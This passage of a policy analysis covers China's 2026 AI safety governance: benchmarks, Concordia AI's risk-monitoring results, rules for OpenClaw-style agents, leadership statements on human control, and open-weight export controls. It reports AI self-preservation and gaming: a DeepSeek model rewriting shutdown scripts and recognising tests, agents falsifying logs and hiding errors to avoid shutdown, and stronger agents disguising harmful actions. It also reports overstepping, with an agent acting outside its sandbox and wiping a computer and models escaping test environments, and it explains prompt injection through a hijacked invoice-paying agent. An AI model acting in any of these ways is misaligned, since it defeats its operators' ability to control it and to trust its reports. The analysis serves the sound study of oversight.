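The first tests after the update left out most of the new material. CAICT invited companies to register for a round in June and July 2026. The tests Ding picked out from the announcement covered coding models, development platforms, smartphones, automated security tests with agents, and an "AI coding autonomy rate". CAICT listed the autonomy rate under infrastructure, so it may measure how much of the code is Chinese-made, though it sounds like a measure of how independently AI can write software. Concordia AI noted that the planned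 tests covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

### A second benchmark under the industry ministry

In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard platform to help with compliance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

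The testers plan to combine human checks with automated fuzzing, in which software sends a model large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. They want to reduce hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety rules).

The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's testing document for generative AI also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the centre is probably building tests for the list that companies already use when they file a service with the CAC. That would help companies comply, but the list does not include deception or self-replication. "Value alignment" could also mean something narrower here than it does to AI safety researchers, since the first category on TC260's list is violations of core socialist values.

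One of the ministry's institutes has added loss of control to its benchmark but has not published results. Another is starting again with what looks like the older list. Neither benchmark is a legal condition for releasing a model.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. The rules on frontier AI also do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an interview that ChinAI recommended, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan discussed how the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

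Concordia AI filled part of this gap in 2025, when it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform runs the same tests on models from 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and tracks the danger in each area with a risk index. Very capable models with weak safeguards cause the most concern.

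*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports the first results. Over the previous year, the highest risk index on record rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. This record reflects only the riskiest model so far in each category, so it cannot fall, even if most new models are safer.

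The risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices and were the only families that always scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. On average, models with downloadable weights were about as safe as closed ones, except in biology.

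The evidence on loss of control was more indirect. Concordia AI tested models for honesty as an early warning, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. A low score justifies further tests, but a model can give dishonest answers without planning to escape its developers' control.

According to a May 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes to the tests in version 2.0, so the new figures may not be directly comparable with the 2025 percentages.

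Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, gives the most detailed results for a single Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but the two sides agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no say over the tests or findings. The testers used only the model's API, without access to its internal workings. They compared the model with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They covered the platform's four areas and also tested for harmful manipulation.

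The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas, though Concordia AI stressed that this did not necessarily make it less risky to deploy. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its ability to copy or improve itself was limited. But to avoid being switched off, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without extra guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

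When testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails also improved its resistance to these attacks, by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails.

The shutdown result should be interpreted with some caution because the model often recognised that it was in a test. This may have made it behave better than usual, or it may have treated the shutdown as a puzzle in which it was supposed to get around the script. Concordia AI disclosed the problem after checking its logs. CAICT will face the same problem if it publishes scores for its frontier dimension, and a passing score would mean little unless its testers could also show how often the models had noticed the test.

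## OpenClaw and the rules for AI agents

In early 2026, many people in China began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out computer tasks for its owner. The owner installs it on a computer or a rented cloud server, connects it to a language model and gives it access to files, accounts and other programs. Plugins add further abilities. OpenClaw's emblem is a lobster, so Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster".

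The access that makes an agent useful also makes its mistakes more serious. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, but an agent may delete a folder or send a private document to a stranger. Government warnings began within weeks of OpenClaw's spread, and by May three central agencies had issued a policy on agents in general.

### From a software warning to national guidelines

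The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning on 5 February, finding "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. Concordia AI reports that CNCERT, the national cyber emergency centre, warned in mid-March about the familiar problems of malicious plugins and known software flaws. CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand what its user wanted and was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

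A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. These figures don't measure how many people were running the agent.

| Text (2026) | Who it addresses | What it asks for | Force |
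|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability database warning, 5 February | Anyone running the affected versions | Treat them as a security risk | Advice |
| CNCERT warning and later guidance, from mid-March | Users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, with separate advice for each | Guard against hidden instructions, misunderstandings, bad plugins and known flaws | Advice |
| State security guide, March | The general public | Beware of misinformation spread through OpenClaw | Advice |
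| TC260 draft practice guide, spring | People and organisations that deploy OpenClaw | Choose a suitable cloud environment, then install, configure, use and remove the agent securely | Voluntary, and only a draft |
| TC260 report on agents, spring | Mainly those who write standards | Adopt countermeasures to 11 threats and write eight standards | Research |
| Joint guidelines, 8 May | Officials, developers and platforms | Set limits on agents' decisions and preserve the user's final say | Government policy, which needs other rules to bind companies |

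CAICT's AI Industry Alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting examples of good practice and testing the providers' security. This was sensible because a provider that hosts many copies of an agent can correct an unsafe setting in all of them, while officials can only advise people who run an agent at home.

The alliance had been working on agents before OpenClaw became popular. In early February, 13 Chinese companies signed its safety commitments for AI agents, a subject the alliance had dropped from its general commitments in July 2025. Both sets of commitments are voluntary.

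Standards bodies were already drafting a security framework for agents and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president, had warned in a December 2025 lecture that agents would cause unpredictable chains of failures. OpenClaw brought this specialist subject to public attention, and Concordia AI expected it to speed up the standards considerably.

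### Eleven threats and eight proposed standards

TC260's 90-page report moved from one product to agents in general. It groups the risks by what an agent does (perceiving its surroundings, planning, remembering and acting) and identifies 11 threats, with a countermeasure for each. According to Concordia AI, it deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the countermeasures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms", which suggest some concern about losing control.

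The committee proposed eight standards and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. The first priority is a general security framework, and other standards cover testing, the classification of agent applications, and agents that work together. A testing standard could matter most for frontier risk if it covered agents that resist being stopped.

Chinese laboratories have produced evidence that such tests are needed. In an experiment described by Concordia AI, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models tasks that they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Agents that concluded they might be shut down sometimes falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Models with stronger reasoning behaved no better, and they broke the rules more openly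 and justified doing so. The dilemmas were staged, so the rates don't show how often an office assistant would misbehave.

### The guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. They were carrying out the State Council's "AI+" programme, so OpenClaw was not their only reason for acting. Much of the document promotes the use of agents in fields from manufacturing to the courts. The agencies also propose a registration platform and digital identities for agents.

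The guidelines divide decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent is deciding and the final say over its autonomous decisions. Agents must stay within the authority the user has given them.

How strictly officials supervise an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant ministry would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and recalls. Everyday entertainment and office work would rely more on companies' own assessments, reports and platform rules. This division is weak for OpenClaw because many of its uses look like ordinary office work, but with access to a bank account or a company's servers it could do serious damage. A recall would also be difficult to enforce for free software that people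 have copied to their own computers.

The guidelines are less strict than reports have made them sound. In the Geopolitechs translation, a paragraph about research and software tools describes abilities the agencies want developed: noticing when an agent misbehaves, intervening, blocking the action and recovering afterwards. The Straits Times presented improving these abilities as an obligation for developers. "Loss of operational control" appears in a list of risks for security research, alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. The phrase could mean an ordinary malfunction as easily as a system resisting its operator.

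The guidelines are a set of "opinions", so a company would normally face a penalty only under another law or rule. The guidelines tie filing, testing and recalls to existing laws and standards. The agencies also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would have more force than the guidelines.

### An agent that reads email and pays bills

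TC260 gave agents their own risk category in the main text of version 3.0 of its Safety Governance Framework, published in September. It also included an "Agentic AI risk management framework" as appendix 2, which takes up nine pages of the Chinese text. The main text of TC260's framework describes four groups of risks:

- *Identity and permissions.* Someone steals the agent's login or impersonates it, or its owner gives it too much access.
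- *Planning.* The agent misunderstands its task, takes a wrong path or adopts a goal planted by an attacker.
- *Tools.* An attacker takes over a tool or corrupts the information it returns.
- *Memory.* The agent keeps data it shouldn't, remembers things wrongly or stores false information from an attacker.

According to *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, the framework follows these risks through eight stages of an agent's life: design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool calls, memory, output and shutdown. Suppose a small trading company uses an agent to read invoices in its email and pay them, with a limit of 5,000 yuan per invoice. One email contains hidden instructions to send 4,800 yuan to an unfamiliar account and forward the company's contracts. The table applies the eight stages to this case, with safeguards of the kind that Chinese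 guidance recommends.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer gives the agent full control of the mailbox and bank account | Let it read one mailbox and use a restricted payment tool |
| Deployment | Someone steals the login that the agent uses | Give the agent its own identity and a login that expires |
| Instructions | The agent treats the hidden text as an order from its owner | Screen emails and accept orders only from the owner |
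| Planning | It decides to add the unfamiliar account as a new supplier | Reserve new suppliers for the owner to approve |
| Tool calls | It orders the payment of 4,800 yuan | Have separate software check the recipient and block the payment |
| Memory | It saves the false account number and uses it next month | Check stored payment details against the approved list |
| Output | It reports that everything went well | Show the owner the bank's record and a log the agent can't edit |
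| Shutdown | It can still reach the bank after the company stops using it | Cancel its login and any scheduled payments |

The check on the recipient would stop this theft, but the spending limit would not, because 4,800 yuan is below it. A weekly limit would reduce the loss if the recipient check failed.

The separate payment check is the most important safeguard. 虎嗅网 calls this kind of software an "action control layer" and distinguishes it from the model's training, which makes bad behaviour less likely but cannot rule it out. The layer checks each tool call before it takes effect and can prompt a person to confirm risky ones. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second should never receive more authority than the first, and permissions should expire when the task ends.

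CAICT and Xinhua's website published a stricter guide for assistant agents in June, with five levels of security. According to Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), it requires human review of every operation involving money in financial services, and a complete record of transactions. Its status as an industry guide does not make these requirements binding. The guide is about agents' actions, but it also returns to the older concern with what they say, by recommending that they draw on authoritative sources of knowledge and promoting Xinhua's own news archive as one.

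### Where cybersecurity meets loss of control

In the invoice example, the payment check would block the transfer to the wrong account whether a criminal had planted the instruction, the agent had misread the invoice or the agent had deliberately ignored its owner. Familiar security measures can therefore also limit a system that is starting to escape human control.

At a computing conference in October, Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke described a student who told an agent to run a security experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. The agent ran it on the student's work computer instead, and the computer lost all its data. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) presents this as proof that agents can break through isolation. The explanation may be simpler, since the agent evidently already had access to the work computer, and tighter permissions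 could have prevented the loss. Either way, the agent did something its user had not authorised, and no attacker was involved.

In the invoice case, the owner could intervene by pausing the agent after noticing an odd plan, and the control layer could block the payment without waiting for the owner. Recovery would be harder. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer if the company acts quickly, but nobody can make a stranger forget the contracts, so blocking matters more than recovery for an agent that sends emails and money.

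Researchers at Tianjin University have built a system that detects an incident, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. According to Concordia AI, it succeeded at each task more than 90 percent of the time. But because it relies on the agent to help with the repair, it makes more sense after a mistake or a planted instruction than when the agent is trying to hide what happened.

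The user's final say also has practical limits, because an owner who must approve 60 routine invoices a day may soon approve them without reading them. Under the three kinds of decision in the May guidelines, the agent could pay small sums to known suppliers by itself and leave anything unusual for the owner to approve. The approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the payment software, because the agent's summary could be wrong or misleading.

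### Do agent rules make frontier AI safer?

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think Americans who warn about runaway agents assume the agents have "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". The experts argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or switch it off. If they are right, good agent rules would prevent most of the danger, and regulators could improve the rules by studying everyday failures instead of waiting for a catastrophe.

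This argument is strong when applied to the agents most people use. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer at Ant Group, told the October conference that agents were clever but childish and very easy to mislead, and that he had never worried about how bad they were. In one experiment that Concordia AI summarises, attacks hidden in plugins succeeded 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for simpler attacks. Better checks on plugins and permissions would reduce this danger whether or not superintelligence is ever developed.

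The argument weakens as agents get better at finding flaws in software, because the limits on them are also software. TC260's framework describes models that broke out of test environments and disabled shutdown scripts. Better agents may also be harder to catch. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate behaviour. If a company relies on agents' accounts of their work to decide whether to intervene, its information would be least reliable for its most capable agents.

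One speaker at the October conference proposed four limits on AI. Under them, an AI may plan but not change its ultimate goal, improve itself but not approve its own "evolution", use resources but not acquire more on its own, and use tools but not extend its own permissions. Access controls can help enforce the limits on resources and permissions. The limits on goals and self-improvement are harder to enforce because they depend on how developers train a model and who decides whether to build a more powerful one.

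Agent rules barely cover those decisions. An AI laboratory might use a coding agent to help design its next model, in work that involves no customers or sensitive industries. Under the May guidelines, this work could look like office work, which calls for lighter supervision. The agent might stay within every limit on its access and still help produce a model that nobody knows how to control.

The rules on AI ethics review come closer to this problem. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees to review projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A committee could in principle question a plan to let agents improve their successors, but it would often be judging its own employer's work.

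## Human control in the statements of the leadership and the security ministry

China's leaders have said far less about frontier AI than the country's standards committees have, but ministries treat the leaders' statements as instructions. In 2024 the leadership devoted one clause to AI safety oversight, and by 2026 Xi Jinping had demanded in a speech that AI always remain under human control. Two months after the speech, the minister of state security published a list of six AI risks that did not include AI escaping its operators' control.

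### From one clause to three systems

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its third plenum, a full meeting that by custom deals with economic reform, and adopted a long decision. In one clause it called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation used by *AI Safety in China*. The committee put the clause in a passage on public safety, next to disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity. It dealt with generative AI in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion. The leaders were therefore treating AI as a possible cause of accidents as well as a source of forbidden content, which went further than the Politburo's passing reference to risks in April 2023. But they did not name a specific danger or a regulator in the clause.

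On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, members hear an expert lecture and Xi gives a speech. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase that *AI Safety in China* had not seen the government use about AI before. He also called AI a potential "global public good", another first. The most practical addition was the instruction to build systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response.

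Most of the session was about growth. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic research, self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, more computing power, and support for companies through tax policy and government purchasing. The official summary does not mention AGI, generative AI or any other specific kind of system. The three new systems were meant to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", a formula Xi had already used in 2018, so the leaders had added systems without stating their purpose any more clearly.

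### An action plan and a new organisation

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, was more technical. Its 13 proposals include shared safety-testing platforms whose results countries would recognise, a global framework for exchanging information about threats, and more research on interpretability (how a model reaches its answers). The plan also calls for ways to trace misuse and safety guidelines for open-source developers.

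Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much effect. The conference issued it in its own name, not the central government's, and nobody identified an agency to carry it out. Chinese laboratories were not required to follow any of its proposals.

Premier Li Qiang used the same conference to propose a global AI cooperation organisation, with few details beyond a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's legislature ratified it that November. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

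The organisation's main business is helping developing countries obtain and use AI. Graylin, a technology executive who attended the conference for the Asia Society, considered two explanations for the organisation. China may want to set standards through its own body before the United Nations agrees on anything binding, or the organisation may complement the UN's similar plans for training and affordable computing power. Graylin thought the first explanation captured Beijing's intentions and the second described what the organisation would do in practice. Either way, it does little to address frontier risk. The goals announced in 2025 were cooperation on innovation, wider access and coordinated governance, and did not include testing dangerous models.

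### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, his first in the event's nine years. Xinhua published the whole speech, so it is easier to interpret than Li's 2025 remarks, which are available only in summary. The second of the speech's four points was about risk. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

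The foreign ministry had already used the phrase in 2023. Xi had first presented monitoring, warning and emergency response as ways to make AI safe, reliable and controllable. In 2026 he tied them directly to human control.

Near the end of the speech, Xi came closer to the language of frontier safety. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控). TC260 uses the same term in more than one sense. Xi also asked how humans should get along with machines once they begin to think. He did not explain how control might fail, mention any model or suggest a limit on development.

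In the sentence straight after the one on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. A listener could cite the same paragraph as evidence that the chief danger was losing control of AI or that it was a foreign government withholding chips.

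Xinhua published an official commentary on this part of the speech two days later. It mentions the need to stop AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare, but the dangers it describes are biased algorithms, feeds that narrow what people see, and misuse of data. Under a heading about keeping AI "always under human control", the commentary lists China's achievements so far: the amended Cybersecurity Law, the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, and standards on AI ethics. Most of these regulate content or state general aims, and none requires a developer to show that it can shut a model down.

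### Chen Yixin's essays

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has written about AI several times for official magazines. In April 2025 he published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, and discussed AI in part of one paragraph. He described its growth as "explosive", accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking those trying to catch up, and wrote that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies are governed. *AI Safety in China* interpreted his use of the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" as suggesting concern about losing control of AI, but the slogan has more than one meaning, so it is weak evidence of that concern.

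That September, Chen wrote about cybersecurity in a magazine run by the CAC. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen accused certain countries of establishing "cyber hegemony" and called their efforts to hold back China's industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity.

A year later Chen devoted a whole essay to AI in the same magazine. Caixin reported its publication on 13 September 2026 and linked it to the security reforms in China's new five-year plan. The opening, translated by Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls AI the main arena of global technological competition. Chen then sets out six risks, which the financial website 金融界 reproduced in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

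1. *Political security.* Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. *Cyberattacks.* New models find software flaws and build attacks much faster, and put critical infrastructure at risk.
3. *Espionage and leaks.* Foreign spies collect data with AI, while Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products. Agents such as OpenClaw can also leak data or let outsiders control a device.
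4. *Technological monopoly.* Some countries use blacklists, export controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. *Social governance.* Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions can worsen prejudice and leave nobody clearly responsible, while the law lags behind.
6. *War.* Militaries that use AI to see, decide and strike more precisely gain the advantage, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

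Chen put the security of the regime first and supported that choice with figures on the spread of AI, including more than 500 million Chinese users by June 2026, since a political rumour could reach more people as AI use grows.

Much of the list applies older categories to AI. In another *Qiushi* essay, in April 2026, Chen had named six general threats to China, which Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. The September list repeats subversion, coercion, espionage and technological rivalry, with AI added. It does not include separatism, terrorism or biological weapons as separate risks.

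By contrast, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, had listed five AI risks at a press conference on 1 September, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Along with harmful content and foreign "technological hegemony", she warned that as models grow more capable, an "extreme" danger of losing control has begun to appear. She placed this risk second on her list and cited recent tests in which agents got around sandboxes, exceeded their permissions and attacked real external systems. TC260 made the same point two weeks later in version 3.0 of its framework.

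The CAC, which began with censorship, was therefore more willing than the security ministry to talk about runaway AI. Their jobs may partly explain this. The security ministry deals with spies and hostile governments, so its minister would look for the person or state behind an attack. The CAC oversees TC260, so its officials hear more about test results.

Chen's remedies could still affect frontier developers. He proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also wanted faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as use. The CAC's 2023 rules exempt research that never reaches the public, so such a law could close one of the largest gaps in Chinese regulation.

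### What worried officials about Mythos

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2026, could find and exploit software flaws by itself. In describing the second risk, Chen cites it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which finding flaws becomes an industrial process and AI systems attack and defend against each other. China Daily's English account omits both models' names.

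Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and complete complicated attacks with less skill and money. His argument holds even if neither model malfunctions. If an American agency aimed such a model at a Chinese power grid, the model would be most dangerous when it followed its instructions exactly. Better alignment would not reassure Beijing, because the problem is who instructs the model.

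Other Chinese reactions also focused on power between states and companies. Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, warned that the breakthrough gave more power to a few technology giants and could intensify geopolitical competition. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to the security ministry. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, was also advertising his company's product when he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June and said China needed its own system for attack and defence (Trivium China, *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"*, 2026).

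It was harder to tell what the leadership thought. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that people who dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy had given him conflicting accounts. Some officials reportedly saw Mythos as another cyber problem like those they had handled for years, while others seemed badly shaken. Chen's essay offers some evidence of one minister's view, since he thought two foreign models worth naming.

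Chen's essay mentions only American models in its paragraph on cyberattacks and leaves out the risk that criminals could use Chinese models to attack systems in China. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, argued that if Chinese laboratories were nine months behind, they would have a model like Mythos nine months later, and criminals could use it to attack Chinese systems that nobody had repaired. Sheehan added that Chinese developers tested for such dangers much less than American ones did, partly because complying with government rules already took so much of their effort.

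### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing was also turning down American calls to slow AI development on the weekend that Chen's essay came out. Anthropic's researchers had warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to pace frontier development worldwide. A slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control a system before someone built a stronger one. It would achieve much less if Chinese developers did not slow down too, so the proposal needed Beijing's support.

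The foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. The Party newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Xie Hui, a researcher at the ministry's think tank, made a longer case on 30 September in Xie (2026), *"中国AI威胁论"*, a commentary for the state news site China.com.cn. Xie mainly objected to a double standard, in which people call military AI innovation or defence when the United States uses it but call similar Chinese research a threat. Xie pointed out that Anthropic worked with American security agencies, and argued that safety was turning into a rule under which whoever caught up fastest was considered the danger.

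Xie was responding to Amodei's statement that Chinese strength in AI could endanger American security, and to a Reuters report on Chinese military robots. Amodei's claim is separate from the one about losing control of AI. A model that nobody can stop would be dangerous in either country, and Xie's argument about double standards does not refute that.

But the suspicion has some basis. In May, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic had published a report on how Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in American chip controls to narrow the gap to a few months. Fudan University's account of the summit presents the report as a call to slow China down. Wanting China to have fewer chips now is consistent with wanting it to join a general slowdown later, since a country with a long lead risks less by waiting. But to officials in Beijing, both requests would leave China behind.

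Chinese experts and companies also told Graylin that if the US government cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories short of it test less thoroughly. But extra chips would improve safety only if developers used them for testing rather than for training stronger models, and Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules.

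Beijing also had less reason to hurry if it thought the danger was manageable. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. The proposal Beijing refused came from a company, and the American government had neither adopted it nor shown any sign of offering it. Another Straits Times headline from that month described Trump as brushing off "AI doomsaying" to protect the American lead.

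### The talks with Washington

China and the United States held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that Beijing had at first shown little interest. Its officials resented American export controls, but came to see that they lost little by talking. That November, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no second round of the AI dialogue after Trump took office in 2025.

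Mythos helped revive the subject. Gewirtz thought it had persuaded the Trump administration, which used to mock AI safety, that dangerous capabilities already existed. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May. Neither side published an agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

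Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was a protocol on good practice so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Two of his other remarks would not make the talks easier to defend in Beijing: he said that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that he wanted to build American values into AI rules for the rest of the world.

People who follow Chinese policy disagree about whether terrorists and criminals are a good subject for China and the United States to start with. Sheehan tentatively suggested on ChinaTalk that China worried less than America about foreign terrorists with AI, because its leaders mostly feared the United States. Gewirtz disagreed, because the Party plans so thoroughly for the worst. Chen's September list gives Sheehan some support, since the threats it names are mainly foreign governments, their spies and political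 enemies. Graylin, however, returned from Shanghai believing that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical crime had better prospects than any proposal about runaway AI.

In September the two governments reportedly went further and agreed on a channel for AI incidents, with a meeting due by November. It isn't clear whether that meeting took place. Participants at the Shanghai conference had discussed a precedent, the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships followed common procedures to avoid accidents at sea. The two navies did not need to trust each other for the agreement to work. For AI, officials would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. A model that breaks out of a laboratory's test environment might count, but a government that reported it would also reveal to a rival how capable the model was.

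Sheehan expected little from a hotline or a grand bargain and preferred regular technical talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities. These talks carry a risk, because a good test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build that ability.

### Control by whom, and over what?

The phrase "human control" has at least three uses in these statements. In the nuclear agreement of 2024, it means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could violate that principle by putting even a perfectly obedient AI in charge of the missiles. In Wang Lihong's account of sandbox escapes, control means being able to restrain a system that does something its operators don't want. In Chen's essay, it mainly means the Chinese state's control over its information, networks and technology.

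Xi's speech allows for the second and third meanings. He spoke of human control rather than Chinese control, and of measures against loss of control, a phrase that would be unusual for a shortage of chips. But he did not describe a system that resists its operators, and he immediately went on to complain about other countries' security policies. The English version shows the usual difficulty of translating *anquan*, referring to AI that is "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

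People at the conference interpreted it differently. A leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice safety still meant security and control of information. Both may be right, because the researcher was judging Xi's words and the contacts were describing what officials do.

State control of AI overlaps with control over a misaligned system, because a government cannot control a model that is beyond human control. But the two aims can require different work. The monitoring and warning systems that Xi wants could serve either aim, depending on what officials design them to detect. If Chen's supervision platform were built around his six risks, it would monitor for rumours, intrusions and leaks, and its operators would not need to check whether Chinese models still followed instructions.

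## Open-weight models and the 2026 draft export controls

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. In August the model got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. By then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and Moonshot could not recall any copies.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Three months later, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that single out models by training compute, size and ranking. None of the CAC's rules on generative AI singles out models this way. The proposal would still leave developers largely free to publish their models' weights.

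### What China gains from open weights

China's shortage of computing power is one of the main reasons for supporting open models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Chinese laboratories can't match American spending on hardware, but developers around the world will improve a model once its weights are public. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to an open model, which helps make up for their weaker chips. Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

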